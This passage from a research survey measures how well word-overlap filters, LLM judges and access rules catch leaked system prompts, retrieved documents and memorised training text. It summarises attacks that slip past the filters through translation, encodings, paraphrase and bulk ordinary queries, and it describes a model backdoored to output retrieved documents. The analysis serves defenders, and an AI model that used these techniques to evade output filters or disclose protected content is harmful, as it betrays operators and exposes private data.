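These figures overstate how much rewording alone weakens a detector. The 2010 systems also had to find the source, and a short reworded passage contains little for a search to match. The Mechanical Turk workers also had instructions to disguise the text heavily. Even so, the drop from 0.71 to 0.27 is a reason not to judge a detector on machine-made disguises.

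Three linguists then labelled every change in the 847 short passages, using 20 types of paraphrase. Replacing a word or phrase with one of similar meaning accounted for 46% of the changes, and adding or deleting words for another 13%. The researchers sorted the passages into six groups by their mixture of changes. They left word replacement out of the sorting because 96% of the passages contained it. The table gives the best recall any system reached in each group.

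| What stood out in the group | Changes per passage | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of text left identical | 7.7 | 0.40 |
| Spelling and format, such as capital letters | 13.8 | 0.20 |
| Word order | 14.3 | 0.17 |
| Added or deleted words | 14.1 | 0.12 |
| Phrases expanded or compressed, such as possessives | 14.1 | 0.10 |
| The same meaning spread differently over the words | 13.5 | 0.08 |

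An example of the last kind is the change from "I've got a hunch that we're not through with that game yet" to "I'm guessing we won't be done for some time". The words in the two sentences don't match one to one, so a list of synonyms would not help.

The group with identical stretches was the easiest to detect, but its passages also had about half as many changes as the others, so the amount of rewriting may matter more there than the kind. The other five groups had almost the same number of changes, yet the best recall ranges from 0.20 down to 0.08 among them, so the kind of change does seem to matter. The smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence, because each group contains a mixture of changes and the systems found very little in any of them.

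Changes that distributed the meaning differently made up only 3% of the total. People who reword text by hand mostly swap and delete words, probably because it is quick. A small sample of real web plagiarism and news stories that reuse agency text had much the same pattern. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues concluded that better handling of synonyms and deletions would let detectors catch most paraphrase plagiarism. This may not work for text reworded by a language model, which can restructure a sentence as easily as it can swap a word.

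### Tests of commercial checkers

Universities mostly buy their detectors, and these products did no better on reworded text than the competition entries. Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues tested 15 web-based checkers, including Turnitin, Urkund and PlagScan, in *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection* (2020). They prepared documents in eight languages from Wikipedia articles, open-access papers, student theses and web pages. They copied some text directly, replaced words with synonyms in some, paraphrased some by hand, and translated some by hand and with Google Translate. Two or three people then scored each result from 0 (at most one sentence found) to 5 (all or almost all of the reused text found).

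Averaged over the 15 products, the scores were 2.4 for direct copies, 1.9 for synonym replacement, 1.1 for paraphrase and 0.3 for translation. Even direct copies scored badly, because many products did not have the source in their databases. Only one product found a Czech thesis that was freely available on a university website. An operator checking for leaks has the source, so the results for Wikipedia articles, which every product should have been able to find, are more relevant. Those averages were 3.9 for direct copies, 2.9 for synonym replacement and 1.5 for paraphrase. The best product for paraphrased Wikipedia text scored 2.8, which is close to finding half of it.

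Nearly all the checkers failed to detect translated text. When one did report a match in a translated document, the match was usually in the reference list, which stays the same in any language. Some also matched text translated from Slovak into Czech, because the two languages share many words. Akademia, a system from Kosovo, was the exception, with a score of 1.1. It was the only product that analysed meaning, and it let users choose a language to check for translated sources. It scored 2.1 for direct copies, so translation lowered its score much less than the others'.

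The tests took place in 2018 and 2019, and several companies told the researchers that they had since fixed some of the problems. In *Paraphrase Detection*, Becker, Ruas and colleagues (2023) compared methods rather than products. They trained a classifier on each of seven ways of comparing two texts to decide whether pairs were paraphrases. They used 12 collections of pairs, some written by people and some by machines.

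The classifier that used 3-grams (sequences of three characters or three words) had an F1 of 0.84 on passages in which a language model had replaced some of the words. Its F1 was 0.09 on pairs of captions that different people had written for the same photograph. The classifier that used embeddings from BERT, an early language model, scored 0.95 on both. On PAWS-Wiki, a collection that includes pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, the BERT classifier scored 0.54 and the 3-gram classifier scored 0.68. The researchers had made the negative examples for several collections by pairing texts at random, and the BERT classifier scored at least 0.94 on all of those. Telling a paraphrase from an unrelated text is much easier than telling it from a text on the same subject, and a bot's harmless answers are usually on the same subject as its prompt.

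Becker and colleagues also found that machine paraphrases were generally easier to detect than human ones. This is no longer very reassuring, because the machine paraphrases in their study came from older methods, and some differ from the original by only a word or a punctuation mark. Current models can rewrite a whole passage.

### How leaks differ from plagiarism

Leak detection has a large advantage over plagiarism detection because the operator already has the source, which is the system prompt. A plagiarism checker has to find the source among billions of pages before it can compare anything, and it fails completely if the source is missing. Gienapp and colleagues had trillions of document pairs to compare, so they ruled out methods whose running time grows with the product of the two texts' lengths, such as the 2014 winner. An operator has only one pair to compare for each answer, which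 makes slower and more thorough methods practical.

Disguising a leak takes much less effort than disguising plagiarism, because the model does the rewriting. A translation or summary of a system prompt is as easy to request as a copy. Gienapp and colleagues justify ignoring heavily reworded text partly on the grounds that people plagiarize to save time, and rewriting every phrase defeats that purpose. They also point out that extensive paraphrasing hardly ever appears in the many dissertation scandals of recent years. This is a good argument about plagiarists, but it does not apply to leaks, where disguises that are rare in dissertations may be common. A detector's average score on a plagiarism collection could therefore greatly overstate how well it detects leaks.

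Secrets can also be very short, like the 12-word refund rule. Copied passages in a thesis may run to pages, so a detector can miss most of the sentences and still find enough to raise suspicion. The best system of 2010 had a recall of 0.13 on passages of up to 50 words. The 2010 systems also had to search for the source, but a shorter text always has fewer words that can remain after rewording.

Repeated copying makes plagiarism easier to detect, but repeated attempts to extract a prompt make a leak more likely to get past a filter. Suppose a thesis has ten disguised passages and a detector has a 30% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, it will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and a reader can then examine the whole thesis. Foltýnek and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice, with ten of the 15 products scoring better on documents assembled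 from five sources than on documents with one. Now suppose a leak filter catches 90% of leaks and someone obtains the same prompt in ten different wordings. If the chances are again independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Real attempts are not independent, but the person can stop after finding one wording that works.

Plagiarism checkers and output filters also differ in how false alarms can be handled. A plagiarism checker reports to a person, who Foltýnek and colleagues insist must always make the final judgement, while an output filter usually has to decide before the user sees the answer. PAN's precision figures are likely to be too favourable for output filters. Kraus relays a criticism that the organisers inserted passages at random, often into documents on unrelated topics, where the two documents share only the copied text. A bot's harmless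 answers overlap with its prompt, as the hobby bot's refusal did, so an operator who loosens a filter enough to catch paraphrases should expect more false alarms than the competition results suggest.

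## How many leaked system prompts do overlap detectors miss?

The best evidence on this question is the set of 500 answers that Dong and colleagues labelled by hand, because their labels don't depend on an overlap score. They ranked their models' answers by ROUGE-L and took 500 at even intervals down the list, so the sample runs from unrelated text to exact copies. The table shows how ROUGE-L did at four thresholds, along with an LLM judge (a language model asked to decide whether an answer is a leak) and a combination of the two. The counts are calculated from the published rates and error totals.

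| Method | Leaks flagged (of 150) | Leaks missed | Harmless answers flagged (of 350) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.9 | 55 | 95 | 0 | 36.7% | 100% |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.8 | 81 | 69 | 0 | 54.0% | 100% |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.6 | 105 | 45 | 0 | 70.0% | 100% |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.46 | 119 | 31 | 0 | 79.3% | 100% |
| LLM judge | 140 | 10 | 17 | 93.3% | 89.2% |
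| ROUGE-L and LLM judge combined | 143 | 7 | 1 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

At a threshold of 0.9, ROUGE-L misses almost two thirds of the leaks. Lowering the threshold to 0.46 catches 64 more leaks without flagging any harmless answers, so the higher threshold has no advantage on this sample.

At least one of the 95 misses at the 0.9 threshold is due to added text rather than rewording. The answer repeats the hobby bot's prompt with only one spelling changed, but it also adds some suggestions and scores 0.750. Added text lowers this score but not ROUGE-L recall, so a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter here than it would be for recall.

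### Combining word overlap with an LLM judge

The judge was Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It read the system prompt, the extraction query and the answer, with instructions to find as many leaks as possible. Its most typical false alarm was an answer that introduced the system prompt but did not include it. Warning the judge about this in its instructions did not solve the problem.

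The combined method first labels any answer with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.46 as a leak. The judge then gives a verdict and a written reason for each remaining answer. The method accepts a verdict of "leak" only if the reason contains the word "translate" or "ASCII", a standard that represents characters as numbers. This adds 24 leaks to the 119 that ROUGE-L finds and produces one more false alarm.

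The combined method caught 24 of the 31 leaks that ROUGE-L missed at its best threshold. The judge connected those 24 with translation or encoding, which gives a rough idea of the kind of leak ROUGE-L misses.

For example, the judge correctly called the do-it-yourself paraphrase (ROUGE-L score 0.374) a leak and explained that it paraphrased the whole prompt. But the judge's reason contained neither of the required words, so the combined method labelled the answer harmless. Every full paraphrase that scores below 0.46 will be missed in the same way unless the judge's reason contains one of the two words.

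The rule can also produce false positives. One system prompt told the model to act as an elocutionist, and the answer gave public speaking tips that followed the prompt's list of tasks. Human annotators labelled the answer harmless. The judge called it a leak, while noting that it "does not directly translate" the prompt. The combined method accepted the verdict because the judge had used the word "translate".

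Searching for two words was a reasonable shortcut for the researchers, who knew which disguises their queries requested and had 596,992 answers to label. They estimated that labeling the answers by hand would take about 3,582 hours. An operator can't predict the disguises and would need a rule that also accepts paraphrases. Such a rule would probably bring back some of the judge's other 16 false alarms.

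### Why these are not field rates

The 79% catch rate for a ROUGE-L filter is not a reliable estimate of how it would perform in a real product. The sample came from the researchers' 44 queries, many of which asked for an exact copy. Someone who expects a filter would ask for something else. The system prompts were also short, averaging 70 words, while a commercial prompt can run to thousands.

Dong and colleagues chose the 0.46 threshold because it gave perfect precision on these 500 answers, then reported its precision on the same answers. A few new harmless answers will probably score above 0.46. The judge's instructions were also refined several times, so its results may be somewhat inflated too. Even without these problems, the sample has only 150 leaks, so recall at 0.46 could be anywhere from about 72% to 85%.

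A second test from the same research more closely resembles what a determined user might do. The researchers chose seven queries designed to extract the prompt through translation or encoding, and mixed the results with ordinary questions. They designed the test to evaluate probes, which read a model's internal state before it answers. Of the 4,876 cases, 1,026 were leaks. ROUGE-L detected 45.1% of the leaks at a threshold of 0.8 and 65.9% at 0.4. The LLM judge detected 99.5%, but about a quarter of the cases it flagged were harmless.

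Even 65.9% overstates ROUGE-L's performance, because the model answered each query 16 times and the researchers counted a leak as detected if the filter flagged any one of the leaking answers. In about a third of the cases, every leaking answer got past the lower threshold. Three of the seven queries also mention translation but ask for the output in English, which probably explains why so many answers were close enough to the original to score 0.8. Recall must have been lower on answers that were actually in another language.

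### The 5-gram filter on newer models

The 5-gram filter that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023 stopped requests for an exact copy of the prompt, but how well it stopped requests for an altered copy depended on the model. Averaged over three collections of prompts, requests for altered copies recovered 72.3% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, 35.2% from Vicuna-33B and 0.1% from Alpaca-7B. Without the filter, plain requests recovered 95.2%, 93.5% and 67.9%, respectively.

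The researchers inferred that filters will become less useful as models become more capable, because a better model can follow more kinds of instructions for disguising its output. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the three models differ in training as well as size and the researchers did not try the altered requests on GPT-4.

Nearly all the successful leaks came from a formatting change that left the prompt's words in their original order. None of the three models could reliably apply the other alteration, a simple cipher. A filter that removed stray symbols before comparing the texts might have blocked most of the leaks, so the experiment provides little evidence about paraphrases.

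Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, repeated the test on three newer OpenAI models. They used 59 extraction queries from the Raccoon benchmark and 30 system prompts from each of two collections, one resembling the prompts of real applications and the other consisting of short task instructions. They then ran the same queries again, adding a requirement to answer in a particular language, such as Portuguese or French. An LLM judge decided whether each answer contained a paraphrase of the prompt. The table gives the share of answers that leaked, before and after filtering, and the proportion of leaks the filter removed.

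| Model and prompts | Original queries: leaks without and with filter | Removed | Other languages: leaks without and with filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, application prompts | 42% → 18% | 57% | 35% → 32% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, application prompts | 59% → 3% | 95% | 59% → 48% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, application prompts | 27% → 5% | 81% | 17% → 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini, task instructions | 22% → 9% | 59% | 25% → 22% | 12% |
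| GPT-4.1-mini, task instructions | 42% → 1% | 98% | 37% → 29% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini, task instructions | 20% → 1% | 95% | 15% → 10% | 33% |

With the original queries, the filter missed between 2% and 43% of the leaks. When the query specified another language, it missed between 65% and 91%. These percentages are approximate because they come from rounded averages, but the difference is far too large to be due to rounding.

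GPT-5-mini stands out because the filter missed about two fifths of its leaks even with the original queries. It seems to reword its instructions much more than the other models do. With the application prompts and no defence, the judge counted 42% of its answers as leaks, but only 2% had a ROUGE-L recall above 0.9. For GPT-4.1-mini, the two figures were 59% and 61%. On a separate set of 22 politely worded requests, the judge found leaks in 54% of GPT-5-mini's answers, while ROUGE-L recall detected none. That result is hard to reconcile with Jawad and Brunel's description of ROUGE-L recall as particularly suited to detecting paraphrased reproductions.

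Their judge is told to reject any answer that does not fully preserve the prompt's meaning, so it could count a summary that gives away the main points as harmless. In one test, it also counted fewer leaks than the overlap measure. When the researchers put a decoy instruction before the real task instructions, 51% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to the Raccoon queries reproduced over 90% of the prompt, but the judge counted only 21% as leaks. The paper does not compare the judge with human labels, so its figures are less reliable than those for the 500 hand-labelled answers.

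### Do filters get worse as models improve?

The results for other languages support the prediction by Zhang and colleagues. The filter removed a smaller share of the leaks from each newer model: about a third from GPT-4o-mini, a fifth from GPT-4.1-mini and a tenth from GPT-5-mini. The pattern is the same for both collections of prompts, but three small models from one company are limited evidence.

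Better models do not seem to weaken the filter when the request is for an exact copy. Das and colleagues tested their filter only against requests for verbatim text. With the filter in place, attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while some attacks on the much smaller Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models still succeeded more than 20% of the time. A capable model that obeys a request for the exact wording reproduces the text closely, and an overlap filter is good at catching close copies.

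An operator also needs to know how often the model leaks before filtering, and the evidence conflicts on whether more capable models leak more. Across 11 models, Zhang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.28) between scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the share of prompts they could extract. But when Dong and colleagues tested four models, at least one answer leaked in 66.4% of cases with the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, and in 37.1% with the strongest, GPT-4o. In the tests by Jawad and Brunel, GPT-4.1-mini leaked more than both the older and the newer model. The model on which the filter is least effective is therefore not always the one that leaks most after filtering.

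A model that can produce an encoding won't necessarily use it to reveal its prompt. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) first checked which formats each of seven models could produce, then requested 46 system prompts that all the models had refused to reveal when asked directly. Requests for structured data formats, such as those used in configuration files, often succeeded more than 90% of the time. Encodings that replace or rearrange characters succeeded less often. Small or open-weight models were more vulnerable than heavily aligned ones.

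These researchers used an LLM judge and did not test an output filter. But structured formats can leave whole sentences intact, so an n-gram filter would probably catch many of the leaks that were easiest to obtain. Encodings that hide the wording are harder for such a filter to catch, but the models leaked less through them.

The largest recent survey is *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), which covers 363 models. Each model had a random 16-character code in its system prompt and was told to protect it. An AI agent, directed by a researcher, obtained the code from 296 of them and from four models released later. Switching to a language other than English contributed to 170 of the 300 successes, 119 of which involved French.

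Serpa and colleagues counted a success only when the exact code appeared in an answer, so a simple string search would have blocked all 300. Their results therefore add no evidence against overlap filters. Changing the language helped to overcome the models' refusals but left the code unchanged, as a canary string would need to be for a filter to detect it. For operators whose secret is a set of instructions, though, the survey shows that extraction attempts often involve other languages, where overlap filters are weakest.

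### Translated prompts from commercial services

Zhang and colleagues also used translation to extract system prompts from Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3 Sonnet. They requested each prompt in several languages, translated the answers back to English with Google Translate, and checked whether the versions agreed. They could check the Claude 3 result better because the prompt Anthropic was using on 4 March 2024 was public.

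The researchers extracted Claude's prompt nine days later in Spanish, French and Portuguese. All three versions closely follow the published text, but they lack the same three sentences, on contested opinions, stereotypes and controversial topics, and contain the same new sentence about links and videos. Three separate translations are unlikely to share these differences by chance, so the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had edited the prompt in the meantime.

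Back-translation loses smaller details. In the published prompt's instruction to give "thorough" responses to complex questions, "thorough" became "exhaustive", "in-depth" and "complete" in the three versions. The pronoun for the assistant changed from "it" to "you", "they" and "he". All three versions lack a clause about letting the user know when the age of Claude's information matters, and the comparison can't show whether Anthropic removed it or the model left it out. The Korean version of ChatGPT's prompt was so garbled after back-translation that the speaker seems to be the one who trained the model.

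Bard's versions differ more. The German version ends with a request for feedback, and the Dutch mentions supporting answers with sources, while the French and Spanish do neither. They may be loose paraphrases of one prompt, or partly invented. Nobody outside Google could tell which without the original.

These losses matter less for detecting a leak than for recovering the exact wording. After back-translation, all three versions of Claude's prompt begin "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic", as the published text does, so a 5-gram filter that translated answers into English before comparing them would have flagged all three.

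Translating answers into English before checking them helps less with short secrets. A literal back-translation of the French refund rule is "Never offer a refund greater than 50 dollars without the agreement of a manager." Its ROUGE-L recall is 9/12, or 0.75, compared with 0.17 for the French text, and its F1 rises from 0.16 to 0.69. But it still shares no 5-gram with the original, so the 5-gram filter would let it through. Translation also delays every answer in another language, including harmless ones, and doesn't help detect paraphrases in English.

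### Paraphrases, translations and summaries counted separately

None of these studies of system prompts reports an overlap filter's recall separately for paraphrases, translations and summaries. Jawad and Brunel's comparison of two sets of queries comes closest, since most of the difference between the sets presumably comes from translation. Their original queries produce both exact copies and rewordings, so the 2% to 43% of leaks that the filter missed there is not a miss rate for paraphrases. None of the studies gives any figure for summaries. Wang and colleagues tested translation and rewriting on skill files, and found that exact overlap can disappear while much of the meaning still leaks.

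Part of the reason is that many researchers still use overlap to decide what counts as a leak, as *Breaking Agent Backbones* does. Nayan and colleagues define a leak more broadly, but the leakage figures in their abstract include only exact and substring matches. Those figures would exclude a system prompt that was leaked in full but translated into French.

An operator can fill some of this gap without running an attack, because they already have the system prompt. They can write or generate paraphrases, translations and summaries of it, check by hand that each one reveals the main content, and run them through the filter. This would give a separate miss rate for each kind of leak, though the rates would be specific to that prompt and would depend on how heavily the test versions were reworded.

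## How well do they protect documents supplied to the model?

Operators don't want users to read the system prompt, but they supply documents so that users can learn what is in them. Most products do this with *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which has three steps:

1. A program called a retriever searches the operator's documents for the few passages that best match the user's question. It usually does this by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of each text.
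2. The software puts those passages in the model's context, together with the question.
3. The model writes an answer based on the passages.

A good answer restates the documents supplied to the model. If a sales manager at a grain company asks what a customer pays for wheat, the model should find the contract and give the price. The same answer to a competitor would be a leak. Comparing the answer with the contract can't distinguish the two cases, because the answer and the contract are the same in both.

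Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* that proper use and leakage often look alike in meaning and differ only in intent. They accept that a RAG system will disclose some of what it holds, and advise against giving it highly confidential material such as trade-secret algorithms. But permission matters as well as intent, since an employee who asks about a contract in good faith may still have no right to see it.

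The same conflict affects the design of whole systems. In the *LeakDojo* tests, systems whose answers were more faithful to the retrieved passages also tended to leak more of them. Summarising the passages before the model received them reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful. In tests by Xie and colleagues, summarising also reduced the share of passages recovered in attacks by about a third on average. Both results may overstate the benefit of summarising, because both measures of leakage require a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, and a summary could reveal every important fact in a passage and still score lower.

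Leaks of wording differ from leaks of facts. A publisher may care most about copied paragraphs, while disclosing a patient's diagnosis harms the patient however it is phrased. Leaks can also happen in bulk, when someone collects much of a database through many answers that are each unremarkable.

### Copies and paraphrases in the same test

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*. They tampered with the training of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, so that a hidden signal made it output the retrieved documents, either verbatim or in paraphrase. They then tried two defences on medical questions. The table gives the share of attempts that extracted at least one of the three documents retrieved for each question.

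| Defence | Verbatim extraction | Paraphrased extraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Instruction not to repeat the documents | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The filter compares *named entities*, which are usually names, dates and amounts, though the researchers' example also includes medical treatments. It blocks an answer that shares more than 95% of its entities with a retrieved document. The researchers use the same 95% threshold to define a verbatim copy, so the 0.0% follows from the definitions, because the filter blocked every output that counted as a copy.

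A paraphrase counts as successful if its entity overlap is more than 61%, so the 43.0% that got through the filter had an overlap between 61% and 95%. The filter stopped about a third of the successful paraphrases, presumably because they kept almost every entity.

The true share of leaks that got through may be higher. Peng and colleagues chose the 61% threshold by having GPT-4 judge whether 100 outputs preserved the key information. The outputs that did had an average overlap of 61%, so some of them must have fallen below the threshold, and the success measure would count outputs like those as failures.

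This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of wording than it appears, because the rule ignores wording. A complete rewrite that kept every name and number would count as verbatim. Lowering the filter's threshold to 61% would reduce paraphrased extraction to zero, again by definition, but would also block more harmless answers. The researchers don't report how many harmless answers the filter blocks at either threshold. Their paraphrases were fairly close to the originals, with an average ROUGE-L score of 0.66 across four sets of questions, so an ordinary overlap filter might have caught many of them.

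### Why a newer test found no paraphrases getting through

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated verbatim and paraphrased extraction on three newer small models, using medical conversations, company emails and Python code as the documents. A filter that blocks any output with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 reduced both kinds of extraction to zero on every model and every kind of document.

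The researchers also defined a successful extraction as one with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, so the filter would block every paraphrase that counted as a success. Paraphrases with lower scores counted as failures, however much they revealed. This definition could help explain why the filter's result looks much better than the 2024 one. The table shows how many outputs scored above 0.5 without a filter, as a range across the three models.

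| Documents | Paraphrased extractions above 0.5 | Harmless answers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 60–77% | 0–1% |
| Company emails | 34–59% | 0% |
| Python code | 10–29% | 40–44% |

Between 23% and 90% of the paraphrased outputs would therefore pass the filter. Some probably lost important details, and others may have kept nearly everything, but a ROUGE-L score can't show which.

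On code, the filter would block harmless answers more often than paraphrased leaks. Chen and colleagues explain that functions with similar purposes share much of their syntax and structure, so a correct answer naturally resembles the retrieved code. An operator would need a different threshold for each kind of document, and there may be no good threshold for code.

The researchers' own method makes the model output the documents in an encoded form. The filter checks the encoded text, but the researchers decode it before deciding whether an extraction succeeded. Between 58% and 100% of attempts succeeded, and the filter never lowered the success rate by more than one percentage point. This is a fairer test of a filter because it measures success by what the recipient ends up with. A fair test of paraphrases would need people to judge what each one reveals.

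In *LeakDojo*, too, an answer can pass the filter and still count as a leak. *LeakDojo* tested disguised requests that could get past a check on users' questions. Across 12 combinations of attack methods, adding the output filter left 28% to 58% of the leakage. These figures exclude paraphrases with low recall.

### Collecting a database through ordinary questions

A user can learn what a document contains without asking for it. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked RAG systems 256 natural-looking questions and collected the answers. They measured *extraction efficiency*, the number of different documents extracted divided by the maximum number the questions could have retrieved.

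An output filter with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 hardly reduced extraction efficiency, which fell from 0.87 to 0.85 on medical conversations and from 0.58 to 0.57 on legal contracts. The filter had little copied wording to detect, since the average overlap between the extracted text and the documents was only 0.28 for the conversations and 0.13 for the contracts. For a method that asks for the documents directly, the filter cut efficiency on the same medical conversations from 0.41 to 0.04.

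*LeakDojo* includes the same question-asking method but counts a passage as leaked only if enough of its wording appears in the answer. By that measure, the method obtained 1.0% to 30.6% of the possible passages. The two sets of tests used mostly different documents and models, but much of the gap probably comes from whether reworded passages count as leaked.

The collected answers can partly replace the original database. Wang and colleagues asked 512 questions about a collection of Pokémon facts, with the output filter on, and built a substitute database from the answers. A model using it answered 41% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with at most 3% for substitutes built with two older methods. They describe the copy's performance as close to the original's, which seems generous because the original system scored 94% in another of their tests on the same collection. More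 questions can cover more of a database, and *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports average coverage of 66.8% with 1,000 queries.

Whether this counts as leakage is debatable. Xie and colleagues leave it out of their tests because the collected text is much less like the original documents than the output of methods that try to reconstruct them. That is reasonable if the operator mainly wants to protect the wording, but less convincing for a company that has spent years compiling facts, because a competitor can use those facts in any wording.

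A filter that checks one answer at a time has no good basis for blocking any of these answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a detector on sequences of questions. It caught all the attempts by the two older methods. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, it caught only 3% of the attempts that used ordinary questions. Allowing a rate of 10% raised this to 24%, which is still too low to justify interrupting one legitimate user in ten.

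### Checking facts and names

Peng and colleagues' filter missed many paraphrases partly because it required almost every entity to match. A detector could look for particular facts instead. Suppose the grain company's contract says, "Northgate will supply Halden Foods with 4,000 tonnes of wheat at 212 euros a tonne until 30 June 2028." This sentence has five entities: the two companies, the quantity, the price and the date. Suppose everyone knows the companies do business, but the price is confidential.

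| Answer | Entities kept | ROUGE-L recall | Reveals the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until 30 June 2028, Halden Foods buys 4,000 tonnes of wheat from Northgate, paying 212 euros for each tonne." | 5/5 | 9/19 = 0.47 | Yes |
| "Halden Foods pays 212 euros a tonne." | 2/5 | 6/19 = 0.32 | Yes |
| "Wheat costs Halden Foods a little over 200 euros a tonne." | 1/5 | 5/19 = 0.26 | Roughly |
| "Northgate is a supplier to Halden Foods." | 2/5 | 3/19 = 0.16 | No |

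A ROUGE-L recall threshold of 0.5 flags none of the four answers, and the 95% entity rule flags only the full paraphrase. Lowering the entity threshold would not separate the second answer, which reveals the price, from the last, which is harmless, because both keep two of the five entities.

Searching for the price itself would catch the first two answers but miss the last, which rounds it, unless the software allowed approximate matches or an LLM judge compared the meaning. The search would also work on translated answers if the software recognised different ways of writing numbers. But someone has to decide in advance which facts are secret, and a common figure could cause false alarms.

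Names are often the most useful thing to search for when checking whether an answer leaks a patient record. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details that identify a patient. A search for patients' names could catch this even if the answer paraphrased the rest of the record. Such details are risky even when they are a small part of the answer. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* reports over 90% accuracy at extracting private information from answers in a single subject area.

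The same search fails when the name is in the question rather than the answer. If someone asks what Maria Keller takes lithium for and the model answers "Bipolar disorder", the answer contains no name, date or copied sentence. To catch it, a detector would have to check the question and answer together and classify a diagnosis as private. That detector would also block the answer when Keller's own doctor asked.

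### Deciding who may see a document

Access rules deal with this by checking the user's rights. *Permit* (2026) describes two common methods for RAG: removing documents from the search results, and redacting sensitive fields from the final answer. Removing documents protects better against rewording, because the model can't paraphrase a contract it never receives. The grain company's assistant would give the price to the sales manager but not to a customer. Keller's doctor could ask about the diagnosis, but the model would never receive the record if another patient asked.

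Access rules for whole documents are too coarse when a user is allowed to see only part of one. A warehouse worker may need the delivery quantity from a contract but not the price. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that checking identity before retrieval is not enough, because ordinary permission rules can't easily control what a model does with text already in its context. It recommends finer rules that also depend on the question and the sensitivity of the retrieved content. The operator could store the price separately, so that the worker's question never retrieves it.

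Group conversations need another check, since an answer may reach someone with fewer access rights than the person who asked. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for fixed access lists that cover every participant. Leaving the decision to a language model is riskier. *ARBITER* (2025), a system that does this, was 85% accurate on synthetic data.

Even when software enforces access rules perfectly, overly broad permissions can expose confidential documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts interviewed in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) said the problem is that employees have permission to see so much. A file that was hard to find in a forgotten folder becomes easy to find when an assistant can search for it.

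Software can also carry a restriction over to new text. Kusenberg (2026), a consultant, reports in *Copilot Created the Document* that files Copilot generates now inherit the highest sensitivity label among their sources. In Kusenberg's test with invented data about a company acquisition, the resulting report was labelled "Highly Confidential". Because the label depends on where the information came from, a paraphrase of the contract would get the same label as a copy, and so would a report that took only a harmless detail from it.

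These access rules do not prevent bulk collection from a service that lets every user ask about every document. A subscriber to a medical database, for example, is allowed to receive each answer, so an access check will not block any of the questions.

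## How well do they catch memorised training data?

To stop a model reciting its training data, a developer has to check each answer against hundreds of gigabytes or more of text, rather than a single system prompt. The model can repeat a passage from that text with no document in its context. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) defines *memorisation*, loosely, as a model assigning unusually high probability to particular sequences because of its training. *Extraction* means getting the model to produce one of those sequences, and some memorised text is never extracted.

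A match with the training data does not prove memorisation, because a chatbot may be repeating a sentence from the user's message, and short phrases match by chance. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum length for a match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets its threshold by measuring how readily a model produces comparable text from outside the training data. An output filter doesn't have to prove where the model got a passage, but it also has to deal with chance matches, because the training data is large enough to contain almost every common short phrase.

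### An exact-match filter, step by step

Methods that compare two texts word by word are far too slow for a whole training collection, so filters look up n-grams in an index. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one called MemFree, which works like this:

1. Before anyone uses the model, software reads through the training data and collects its 10-grams, here runs of ten tokens. It keeps only those that occur repeatedly, because models are likelier to memorise repeated text.
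2. The software stores them in a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions convert each 10-gram into positions in the row, and the software sets the bits there to 1.
3. When the model proposes its next token, the software joins it to the previous nine and checks the positions for that 10-gram. If any bit is 0, the 10-gram is not in the index and the token stands.
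4. If every bit is 1, the software rules out the token and the model picks another.

A Bloom filter never misses a 10-gram that is in the index, but it occasionally gives a false alarm when other 10-grams have set the same bits. For the Pile, a public training collection of about 800 gigabytes, the index took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for an index of every 10-gram. The smaller index protects privacy less well, because it would leave out a person's address that appears only once in the training data.

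The index also can't detect near matches, because changing one token in a 10-gram gives it a completely different set of positions. Five evenly spaced changes are enough to break every 10-gram in a 50-token passage. The other 45 tokens stay intact, giving a ROUGE-L recall of 0.9, which is a leak under even the strictest grading threshold described earlier. MemFree can produce such a copy by itself, because it makes the model change a token and then lets it continue.

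### The warning from 2022

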